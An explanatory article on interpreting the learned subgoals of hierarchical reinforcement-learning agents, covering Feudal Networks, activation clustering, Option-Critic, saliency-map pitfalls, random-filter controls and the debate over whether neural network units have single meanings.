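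Liu and colleagues also replaced the generated images with frames from an expert's successful run, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. In a simulated pushing task, success rose from 80 to 90 per cent on short problems, from 63.3 to 93.3 per cent on medium ones and from 53.3 to 83.3 per cent on long ones. On a set of ten two-stage tasks, it rose from 60 to 88 per cent. They suggest that some of the generated subgoals were unreachable, badly timed or poorly drawn, or came from videos in which the task was never finished. An observer could spot an unfinished task in the video, but would find it much harder to see that a subgoal was out of reach or came a second too early.

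### Comparing the four kinds of subgoal

The table compares a feature map, a screen patch, a decoded image like those Director produces, and a cropped-region classifier. "In advance" means before the agent starts acting on the subgoal.

| | Can a person state it in advance? | Can anyone check that the agent has reached it? | Is its meaning fixed? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | No, someone first has to work out what the map responds to | Only the amount of change is measurable, with no point of completion | No, it can drift during training and differs between agents | No list of objects, but slower early learning than with patches |
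| Screen patch | The place, but not the event | Only the amount of change is measurable, with no point of completion | The place is fixed, but its contents vary from room to room | A grid drawn by hand, and generally lower final scores than with feature maps |
| Decoded image | Roughly, though the picture may omit or invent details | By eye from the picture, or by measuring similarity to the hidden goal | No, the goal codes and the decoder both change during training | A world model and about 20 per cent more computing time than Dreamer |
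| Cropped-region classifier | Yes, once the classifier exists, from its regions and stored example | Yes, with a yes-or-no test at every step | The test is fixed, but a person still has to interpret the regions | An outside program to propose regions; better scores than whole-image matching in all three domains |

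## How else have learned subgoals been read?

An activation overlay covers one feature map on a few frames, and a decoded image shows a single goal. To find subgoals, researchers have also searched large collections of states for those an agent keeps heading towards, points where its behaviour changes, or places where its options end. A pattern across thousands of states is much less likely to be a coincidence than one in a strip of screenshots. But an agent can behave in regular ways without having any subgoals, so a recurring pattern isn't enough to show that it has them.

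### Turning directions into destinations

A Feudal Network's subgoals are directions in a learned space, so they can't be drawn on a screenshot. Vezhnevets and colleagues gave this agent convolutional layers of the same sizes as the sword agent's, followed by layers that turn each screen into a list of numbers. This list is the agent's state, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each subgoal from the meta-controller is an arrow of length 1 in that space.

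The cosine measures how well a movement $a$ matches a goal $g$:

$$\cos(a, g) = \frac{a \cdot g}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The length of the movement makes no difference. The sub-controller's intrinsic reward is an average of such cosines over the last $c = 10$ steps:

$$r^{int}_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i})$$

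Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s_{t-i}$ is the state $i$ steps earlier, and $g_{t-i}$ is the goal the meta-controller set at that time.

To find out where these directions led in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Vezhnevets and colleagues used a counting procedure.

1. At each time step, compute the state and the goal.
2. Work out the movement from that state to each later state, and find the later state whose movement has the highest cosine with the goal.
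3. Add one to the count of the frame with that state.
4. Plot the counts as bars. A tall bar marks a frame that many earlier goals pointed to.

For example, suppose that states have only two numbers, the agent is at (1, 1) and its goal is the direction (1, 0).

| Later state | Movement from (1, 1) | Cosine with the goal |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| (4, 2) | (3, 1) | 0.95 |
| (5, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.80 |

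The frame with state (4, 2) gets the point, and the program moves on to the next time step.

The tall bars fell on frames that a player would recognise as useful waypoints to the key. Two of these frames showed roughly the same locations as subgoals that Kulkarni and colleagues had specified by hand, a ladder and the key. The agent had received no list of objects, so this result is more systematic than the sword overlay, and anyone with the trained agent could repeat the count.

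The height of a bar in this count doesn't show how well the goals matched the frame, because step 2 always finds a winner, even if the best cosine is only 0.1. A frame can also win when its state has barely moved. In the example, a later state of (1.1, 1) would have had a cosine of 1 and beaten all three others. And a frame whose state lies far from all the others could win for many directions because it is the most extreme point on that side of the space. Running the same count with random directions would show how tall the bars get by chance, but Vezhnevets and colleagues report no such comparison.

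The way the meta-controller learns is a more serious problem. When an episode goes better than expected, training turns the goal towards the direction the state moved over the next ten steps. The goals therefore become predictions of what the agent does in successful episodes. If the sub-controller had learned to fetch the key only for the game points, the meta-controller's goals would still come to point along that route, and the bars would still be tall at the ladder and the key.

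Vezhnevets and colleagues tested whether goals influence behaviour, but in other games. In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and has to surface for air, they recorded goals during normal play and fed one to the sub-controller unchanged for a whole episode. They averaged the submarine's position over the episode to make a heat map. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air. In a simulated water maze, they held random goals fixed for 200 steps each and plotted the paths. These results are examples rather than measurements, but they come from a version of the fixed-signal test that nobody published for the sword agent.

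The design also makes it hard for the sub-controller's actions to be completely independent of its goal. The program applies a linear transformation with no constant term to the goal, then multiplies the result into the scores of all the actions. Without a constant term, the network can't easily replace the goal with a fixed signal. This guarantees that the goal has some influence on the actions, but not that the agent moves in the requested direction.

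A direction has no end point, so reading one as a destination is an interpretation, even when the goal works. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions partly because the same one can be useful in many places, as "swim up for air" is anywhere under water. The tall bar at the key shows where a direction led in one room, and the same direction might lead somewhere quite different in the next.

### Clusters of activations

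Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, looked for options in DQN, an agent that has no meta-controller and receives no subgoals. They recorded 120,000 game states and the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer in each state. They reduced the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Then they used t-SNE to place the states on a flat map, where states with similar activations end up close together.

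To interpret the map, Zahavy and colleagues wrote programs to extract features from each game, such as the player's position or the oxygen level, and coloured the dots by one feature at a time. They also drew arrows between consecutive states. They interpreted a group of clusters as an option if it had a clear entry and exit.

Their best example comes from *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above the bricks and destroys many of them without coming back down. In three clusters of states, the agent was digging on the left. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished, and all the arrows out of them passed through a single point on the map. "Dig the left tunnel" therefore fairly describes the agent's behaviour, which has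 an observable beginning and end.

In *Seaquest*, they found an option for refuelling. It could start in either of two areas of the map, depending on how much oxygen was left when the submarine picked up a diver, and it ended in one cluster where the oxygen was rising. In a second refuelling cluster, the agent had surfaced before using up its oxygen. Someone watching a few episodes might well have missed the difference.

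Zahavy and colleagues also automated the analysis. A modified version of K-means, a standard clustering method, assigned each state to a cluster by considering its neighbours in time as well as the state itself. Every move from one cluster to another then counted as a skill. They tried between 15 and 25 clusters and chose the best version on four criteria:

- how closely the clusters reproduced the agent's own estimates of future reward;
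- how tightly each cluster's states were packed;
- how rarely play crossed from one cluster to another;
- how few different clusters play moved on to from each one.

None of 10,000 random clusterings scored better on these criteria. Random clusterings are easy to beat, though, because consecutive frames look alike and so tend to have similar activations. Even grouping frames by when they occurred in an episode would usually put consecutive frames in the same cluster. The test shows that the clusters capture some structure in the game, which could come from the agent's plans or the game itself.

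The clusters also depend on the data used to form them. In a small maze, an agent had to walk to a ball and back over much the same squares, so clustering by position mixed up the two journeys. When Zahavy and colleagues mirrored the coordinates of the return journey, the clusters matched the agent's two skills. In the Atari games, they relied on DQN's activations to make such distinctions. If a network doesn't separate walking towards a key from walking away with it, a map of its activations probably won't either. Since people choose how to colour the map, they are most likely to find the subgoals they already had in mind.

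In *Breakout*, DQN dug its whole tunnel without any component that sets subgoals, so similar clusters in the sword agent would not show that its meta-controller had produced them. Colouring the map by the selected signal would help show whether play that starts in the same cluster takes different paths under different signals.

### Subgoals found in the agent's experience

Clustering can also supply a hierarchical agent with subgoals. In *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Rafati and Noelle (2018) started from the two-part agent of Kulkarni and colleagues and replaced its handmade list of objects with subgoals drawn from the agent's memory. Each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

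1. It looks for unusual entries, mainly those with a large positive reward. The state reached in each one becomes a subgoal, and the program removes the entry from the memory.
2. It runs K-means on the rest. This sorts the entries into $K$ groups around $K$ central points, called centroids, and each centroid also becomes a subgoal.

They first tried this on a grid of four rooms with a key, worth 10 points, and a lock, worth 40 points once the agent has the key. After 100 episodes of random walking, the program had marked the key and the lock as unusual. With $K = 4$, the centroids lay near the centres of the four rooms. With $K = 6$, two rooms were split in half, and with $K = 8$, the rooms contained one, two, two and three centroids. The agent learned the task equally well in all three cases, and after about 40,000 episodes it succeeded every time. An agent without a hierarchy found the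 key and then stayed near it.

The number of clusters made no difference, which helps learning but makes the subgoals harder to interpret. With $K = 4$, the subgoals look like "go to the next room", a concept people use. With $K = 8$, several are parts of rooms that no one would name. Both sets worked, so an agent's success is not evidence that its subgoals match human concepts. Rafati and Noelle also acknowledge that they chose four because they knew there were four rooms.

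A centroid is also easy to misread. The program counts the subgoal as reached when the agent enters any square in the cluster. With one cluster per room, the agent is rewarded for stepping through the doorway and may never go near the centroid. But on a map of the grid, the centroid appears as a dot in the middle of the room, which suggests that the agent has to walk there.

In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program ran every 100,000 steps with $K = 10$. It identified the key and the doors as unusual experiences, while the clustering picked out ladders, platforms and the rope. Rafati and Noelle removed overlaps, which left 11 subgoals. After about two million steps of training with these subgoals, the meta-controller regularly chose those needed to fetch the key and open a door, which earned 400 points.

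This list looks much like the one Kulkarni and colleagues wrote by hand, but the agent had help finding it. For the first 2.5 million steps, Rafati and Noelle trained the sub-controller to reach locations picked out by an edge-detection program, assuming that edges often belong to objects. The agent therefore spent much of this phase going to ladders, ropes and platforms, and its memory would have contained many states near them. Clustering the experience of an agent that had wandered freely might have given a different list.

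The method for unusual experiences depends on a large reward or a sudden change in the whole screen, such as entering a new room. It can find the key only after the agent has reached it at least once, and it would miss an object that brings no points and changes only a few pixels. If taking the sword earned no points, the method would probably not make it a subgoal, however useful the sword was later.

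Rafati and Noelle's subgoals also carry information that no picture of them would show. In the four-room task, the agent can't see whether it is holding the key. The meta-controller switches to a new subgoal once the agent has picked up the key, so the current subgoal records whether the agent has it. An observer who saw the subgoal "lock" would know where the agent was going, but might not realise that the subgoal also meant the agent had already picked up the key.

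### Where options end

Option-Critic has no subgoals to display, but *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) examines where each option ends and which option is in use.

Whether an option learns to end in a given state depends on a quantity called its advantage:

$$A(s, \omega) = Q(s, \omega) - V(s)$$

$Q(s, \omega)$ is the return the agent expects if it continues with option $\omega$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the return it expects if it chooses again among its options. As *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains, training makes an option less likely to end where continuing is worth more than switching. If continuing is worth 0.6 and switching is worth 0.8, the advantage $Q(s, \omega) - V(s)$ is −0.2, and training makes the option more likely to end there.

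Bacon and colleagues trained the agent in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways and drew a map for each option, with lighter squares where the option was more likely to end. With four options and with eight, the light squares tended to be near the doorways. Doorways are natural subgoals in such a grid, and the researchers had not told the agent about them.

The advantage compares an option with its alternatives, so a light square only means that switching seemed worthwhile there. It doesn't establish that the option's subgoal was to reach a doorway. The option may have reached its subgoal, or it may be useless in that spot, like the stuck options that Liu and Jing found in a similar grid. An option that keeps walking into the wall beside a doorway would also learn to end there, producing the same light square as one that had arrived successfully.

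The maps also depend on a constant that researchers choose and add to the advantage during training. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that options trained only to maximise return tend to disappear, because single actions are enough to solve any task. To prevent this in their Atari agents, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01. If continuing is worth 0.005 less than switching, the advantage rises from −0.005 to 0.005, so training makes the option last longer. A larger constant would remove more endings, so a state where an option never ends isn't necessarily unimportant to the agent.

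Another kind of evidence is which option the agent is using at each moment. Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with two options on *Seaquest* and marked a stretch of play with a bar that was white while one option was active and black while the other was. One option included moving up and the other moving down, and the agent switched between them as the submarine turned around. In *Pinball*, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, they coloured the ball's path by option and noticed that the agent consistently used the same option near the target.

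"Move up" describes what the option does, without explaining why. The submarine might be going up for air, to avoid a shark or to shoot something. The *Seaquest* options were also easy to interpret partly because there were only two. Bacon and colleagues used eight options in their main Atari experiments and don't give a similar description of those.

### Checking learned switches against known subgoals

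None of these interpretations can be checked against a known right answer. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, avoided this problem by using recordings whose subgoals they had set themselves. In one environment, an agent walks across a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells, and in the other, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a smaller grid with four coloured cells. Each task is to visit certain colours in a given order.

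They first trained a network to predict the recorded agents' next actions from what had happened so far, without giving it the tasks. They then froze this network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to adjust its internal activations halfway through its layers so that the predicted actions become more accurate. Despite the similar name, this metacontroller doesn't choose from a list of subgoals.

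The metacontroller stores its current instruction as a short list of numbers, the code $z_t$. At every step it generates a new proposal $\tilde{z}_t$ and mixes it with the old code:

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

The gate $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. If one number in the old code is 0.2 and the proposal is 0.9, a gate of 0.02 gives 0.214, so the instruction hardly changes, while a gate of 0.98 gives 0.886, so the new instruction replaces the old one. The formula allows any mixture, but the trained gate stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped briefly to about 1.

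Kobayashi and colleagues plotted the gate over time next to the true subgoal. In three example recordings from each environment, the gate's jumps coincided with the changes of subgoal, and they call the result "essentially perfect". The grid examples are especially informative because each subgoal is a pair of colours, so a task that requires six coloured cells might contain only three subgoals. An observer who treated every coloured cell as a milestone would have expected about twice as many switches as there were.

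The evidence beyond these six recordings is less precise. To compare many training runs, the paper counts a gate value above 0.5 as a switch and relies on judgment by hand of whether the pattern of switches matched the subgoals. It does not report what share of the true subgoal changes had a switch nearby, or what share of the switches were false alarms. Those two figures would show whether the six examples are typical.

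The match also depended on how Kobayashi and colleagues trained the system. A penalty limits how much information the metacontroller can pass to the frozen network, and the switches lined up with the subgoals only within a certain range of penalties. When they trained both networks together instead of freezing the first, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. Someone who saw only this version might have concluded that the recorded agents had no subgoals.

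The gate shows only when an instruction changes. To find out what the instructions were, Kobayashi and colleagues let the robot move under randomly generated codes and kept those that were active when it reached a particular colour. They then inserted these codes partway through new episodes, with the cells in different places. The robot reached the intended colour 36 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent without the inserted code. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, success rose from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes evidently affect where the robot goes, but calling one "go to blue" overstates its effect, since the robot misses the intended colour almost two times out of three.

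The switches can also be read as marking forks in the recorded behaviour, where the next destination is uncertain. In the grid recordings, the second colour of a pair always follows the first, but several different pairs can come next. During training, the metacontroller receives the whole recording, including the future, and is penalised for each new piece of information it sends. Training therefore favours sending a new instruction only at these forks. In these tasks, the forks are also where one subgoal ends and another begins.

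The two would differ in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The ladders, the rope and the key come in the same order every time, so recordings of skilled play would almost never branch before the explorer has the key. The same method might find a single long instruction, even if the recorded agent had pursued each ladder as a separate subgoal.

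## When does an activation picture mislead?

Researchers use activation overlays and saliency maps to explain what an agent is doing. Both put bright patches over a screenshot, but an overlay shows where a feature map is active, while a saliency map shows which parts of the screenshot affect the agent's decision. Researchers have experimentally tested some explanations based on saliency maps, and several of the faults they found also affect overlays.

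### Activity and influence

A unit can be very active without affecting a decision. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to a skull and another that responds to a ladder. It scores the action "jump" by multiplying their activations by 0 and 5 and adding the results. On a certain screen, the skull unit's activation is 2 and the ladder unit's is 0.1, so the score is

$$0 \times 2 + 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

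An overlay of the skull unit would be bright, and an overlay of the ladder unit would be almost dark. But removing the skull would leave the score at 0.5, while removing the ladder would lower it to 0, so a saliency map for "jump" would highlight the ladder.

There are several ways to compute a saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested three of them on Atari agents:

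- A Jacobian map shows how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly.
- A perturbation map comes from blurring one small area at a time and measuring the change in the output.
- An object map comes from covering one whole object at a time with the background colour and measuring the change in the output.

Overlays avoid two problems with saliency maps because they display numbers that the network computed from a real screen. Some saliency methods blur or cover part of the screen, which produces an image that the game could never show, and the network may respond to it erratically. Different saliency methods can also produce different maps of the same decision.

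Other criticisms are that people pick striking frames, describe the bright areas in human terms and then explain the agent's behaviour without testing the explanation. All of this applies to overlays too. An overlay is also less closely tied to behaviour than a saliency map, because it doesn't show whether the activity affects the agent's next move.

### Explanations that nobody tested

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers to see how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents, and found 46 claims in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers interpreted the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also explained the agent's behaviour. They provided additional experimental evidence for only three of the 46 claims.

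One of those three relied on further runs of the game. In the other two, the researchers changed the game itself. For example, they suspected that an agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right beside it. The agent left the pellet uneaten and carried on as before, which supported their suspicion. If it had eaten the pellet, they would have had to revise or abandon the explanation.

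Many of the other claims were hard to test. Zahavy and colleagues, whose clusters of game states appeared in the previous section, also used saliency maps. In *Seaquest*, they described a diver as "misunderstood as an enemy" because the diver was bright on the map and the agent shot at it. Atrey and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what observation could prove this wrong. They also collected a claim that an agent in a driving game "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target.

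People may misread activation pictures partly because of how they learn games themselves. They sort what is on the screen into kinds of objects, such as balls and enemies, and work out how each kind affects the others. They then naturally assume that a bright patch over the ball means the agent has a concept of a ball.

Their remedy is to state every claim in three parts: an object or property is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. The claim about the sword can take a similar form. The selected map is active when the explorer takes the sword, so the map detects that event, and the agent therefore goes for the sword when given this subgoal. Stating the claim this way shows two weak points. The map might be detecting something else, such as an unusual pose, and the explorer might go for the sword under any subgoal.

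### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested such claims with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can change the position of an object or the number on the scoreboard. This let them run counterfactual tests, which show how the saliency map would have looked if the game had been in a different state. They trained agents on *Breakout* and *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man* in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies.

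In *Breakout*, the gap in the wall of bricks was bright on the saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim the ball at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should be bright wherever it is. When the researchers slid the bricks sideways, however, the tunnel was dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness seems to have depended on the tunnel's position, so the map was not evidence that the agent could recognise tunnels in general. An agent without that ability could still dig the left-hand tunnel in every game, as the one studied by Zahavy and colleagues did.

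In *Amidar*, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps;
- fixing it for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

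The experiment used 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of play. The agent's reward changed under all four treatments, usually because the player died early, so the displayed score influenced its play. But the score's brightness on the object maps hardly changed. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from −0.10 to 0.286. Even at 0.286, one accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but nobody could have used them to tell when the agent was about to start playing badly.

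In the third case, enemies close to the player seemed brighter than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. To test this, the researchers recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and correlated each of the five enemies' brightness with its distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical). Then they moved the enemies closer or further away and calculated the correlations again. If nearness makes an enemy bright, the correlations should be clearly negative both times.

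| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, ordinary play | Perturbation map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that an enemy's brightness depends at most very weakly on its distance from the player. The perturbation maps also suggest how a viewer could overestimate the effect of distance. In ordinary play, brightness and distance are negatively correlated for all five enemies, so a viewer could have noticed a real but weak tendency for nearby enemies to be brighter. When the researchers moved the enemies, this tendency nearly vanished for three of them, reversed for enemy 2 and remained only weakly for enemy 1. Something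 other than distance must have produced most of it. For instance, enemies might come close to the player mainly in parts of the board that are bright for other reasons.

The test isn't perfect, since moving an enemy changes its place on the board as well as its distance from the player. The researchers also chose their agents arbitrarily, because they wanted to test the method of explanation rather than explain any particular agent. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

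### The same frames throughout training

Another remedy is to measure many frames instead of looking at a few. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) turned saliency maps into numbers in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

1. They put together a fixed set of 50 frames and labelled the pixels that belong to each object.
2. They computed a saliency map for every frame. Their main method starts from the network's output and passes the credit for it back through the layers to the pixels, keeping the total the same.
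3. They added up the saliency on each object and averaged over the frames, which gave each object a share.
4. They repeated this at intervals during training.

Because the frames never change, any change in the shares must come from the network.

In *Breakout*, agents trained with four different learning algorithms all shifted saliency from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle early in training, before their results noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose to about 60 per cent for DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, but stayed at about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all ended up scoring around 400 points, so this difference did not show in their scores.

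Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had little saliency, affected none of the agents. Three other ways of computing the maps showed the same differences in saliency. Here saliency gave a testable prediction of which agents would fail, and the prediction was correct.

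The same procedure would work for activation overlays. A researcher could run 50 fixed frames through copies of the sword agent saved during training and record how strongly map 17 responds to each object. This would show whether the map came to represent something different as training went on.

However, one of the rules for choosing frames would need to change. Beylier and colleagues use only frames in which all the labelled objects are present and none overlap. This excludes the moment when the explorer touches the sword and every frame after he has taken it.

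### How often would a map fit by luck?

With enough maps and scenes to choose from, a researcher will probably find one that matches a milestone by coincidence. Suppose a strip has ten frames, and the explorer takes the sword in one of them. A map that has nothing to do with swords is active in any given frame with a probability of 0.1, regardless of what it did in the other frames. The chance that it is active in the sword frame and dark in the other nine is

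$$0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.039$$

So a single map, chosen in advance, would rarely produce a strip like this by luck. But if there are 32 such maps and they vary independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.039)^{32} \approx 0.72$$

Dilokthanakul and colleagues drew only the map that the meta-controller had selected, so they didn't have 32 maps to choose from in each scene. But a researcher who draws one map per strip can still choose among milestones, rooms and recordings, and each new strip is another chance of a lucky match.

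| Combinations of map and strip to choose from | Chance that at least one fits by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |

These figures depend on the assumptions. Real maps often change together, which reduces the number of independent chances of a coincidental match. But a lot changes on the screen when the explorer takes an object, so an unrelated map is more likely to become active at that moment than at an average one. The sword picture may not be a coincidence, but it is weak evidence unless we know how many other pictures the researchers could have chosen.

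Neuroscientists have made the same mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found activity in parts of its brain that seemed related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

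To report the sword map fairly, researchers would choose the frames before looking at the activations, for instance by using the frames from every time the explorer takes a sword in 100 episodes. They would also show all 32 maps on the same brightness scale.

A good test would also count false alarms, the frames in which the map is active but the explorer isn't taking a sword. Suppose he takes a sword in 10 frames out of 10,000, and the map is active in 9 of those 10 and in only 1 per cent of the rest. One per cent of 9,990 is about 100, so the map is active in roughly 109 frames, and only 8 per cent of them show the explorer taking a sword.

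False alarms have undermined similar claims about image classifiers. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways to decide whether a unit detects a particular kind of object. One popular method uses the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly. If 50 of them show lamps, the unit counts as a lamp detector. This ignores all the lamps that leave the unit inactive and all the other objects that activate it slightly less. When Gale and colleagues counted these too, they found that even the most selective units missed many examples of their supposed object, had many false alarms, or both. The sword strip is a much smaller sample than 60 images.

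### Random filters

A feature map could pass all these checks even if training had never shaped it to detect anything. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Norton reported on Atari agents whose convolutional filters were frozen at random weights, with only the later layers trained.

In *Pong*, where scores range from −21 to 21, three agents with frozen filters averaged 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7. Three agents that also trained their filters averaged 14.4, 20.5 and 20.6. So the agents with frozen filters could play very well using features that were neither designed nor learned for the game.

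Trained filters made more difference in *Breakout*. In a version that repeats the player's previous action a quarter of the time, agents trained with frozen filters averaged about 55 points, compared with 298 for an agent with trained filters. Norton tested only four games, and none of the agents were hierarchical.

The frozen agents learned only in the layers after the convolutional ones. The first trainable layer had 64 units, but the three *Pong* agents used only 5, 7 and 11 of them. When Norton switched those units off, the score fell to −21, the worst possible result. These units evidently combined the random features into something the agent needed.

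A convolutional map that lights up at a key is not necessarily a learned key detector, even if the agent is good at fetching keys. A random filter can respond to a bright object on a dark background, or to a certain arrangement of edges, and so become active whenever the explorer reaches a key, even before the agent has had any training. Later layers may even learn to use that activity.

Dilokthanakul and colleagues' filters did change during training, so they may have come to detect useful things, but overlays from the trained agent alone can't show whether they did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, and notes that saliency maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise a network's weights. For the sword agent, this control would mean passing the same frames through an untrained copy and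 drawing its 32 maps. If some of those maps were also active only at the sword, the original picture would be no evidence that training had produced a sword detector.

A more ambitious experiment would train the whole feature-control agent with frozen random filters. Its subgoals could no longer drift, because map 17 would respond to the same patterns throughout training. If this agent scored as well as the original, learning better filters could not have been the main benefit of the feature-control reward.

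### Does one unit have one meaning?

The phrase "the sword map" also assumes that a single map responds to a single kind of thing. For years, most interpretability researchers doubted that units in a network work this way. Their best-known example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to unrelated things, was a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than units packs unrelated concepts into the same unit. Anthropic (2023) stated that the individual neuron, or unit, is not "a natural unit for human understanding". This view led many researchers to use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations using a much larger set of features.

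In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped to establish this view, argued that it was mistaken. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the confusing units in InceptionV1 mainly to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools for studying it. With a better design, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

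Cammarata found much the same in language models. In Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. A unit's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Many units that seem to mix concepts started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

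Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each unit contributes to a language model's output, as well as what makes it active, and found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one unit is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the unit pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John.

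An automated description of when this unit is active didn't mention "John". An activation overlay has the same limitation, because it shows what makes a map active but not what the map contributes. Even if most units have one clear role, a researcher who looks only at the inputs may see a confusing mixture, or may mistake one of several triggers for the whole role.

Other studies support parts of this newer view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own units form as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, wrote short descriptions of units in another language model. Given a description, a second model was 95 per cent accurate at telling apart random text and passages that activated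 the unit. But Tigges and colleagues also say that some units really are polysemantic, and that weak activations are harder to describe than strong ones.

Critics doubt that this makes networks much easier to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 language models need to predict each word or word fragment almost as well as before. Larger models needed more units, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each unit is readable, researchers might therefore have to read more of them as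 models grow.

Nearly all of this newer evidence comes from language models. The main exception is Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, which classifies photographs. Neither kind of network chooses actions in a game, so the 90 per cent figure may not apply to the sword agent's 32 maps.

If Cammarata's account carries over to small game-playing networks, it still gives little support to the sword reading. In the InceptionV1 experiments, units in networks with less room covered broader categories, such as all kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. A layer with only 32 maps might likewise have one that responds to any small object the explorer can pick up. The game has far fewer kinds of object than a large collection of photographs, so 32 maps may be enough for finer distinctions, but the published overlays can't show whether the agent made them. The older view predicts that the map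 also responds to things unrelated to swords. On either view, "sword" could correctly describe the frames in the picture without covering everything the map responds to.

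## How can interventions test what a feature means?

An overlay records when a feature map is active, but even a complete record couldn't show what makes the map active or whether the agent would behave differently without it. To find out, a researcher has to change something and observe the effect.

To test whether a feature map tracks the object it supposedly detects, researchers can change the scene, for instance by erasing an object from the screen, and see whether the map still responds. They can also silence the map (ablation) to test whether the agent needs it, or write chosen values into it (activation editing) to test whether its activity is enough to produce the behaviour.

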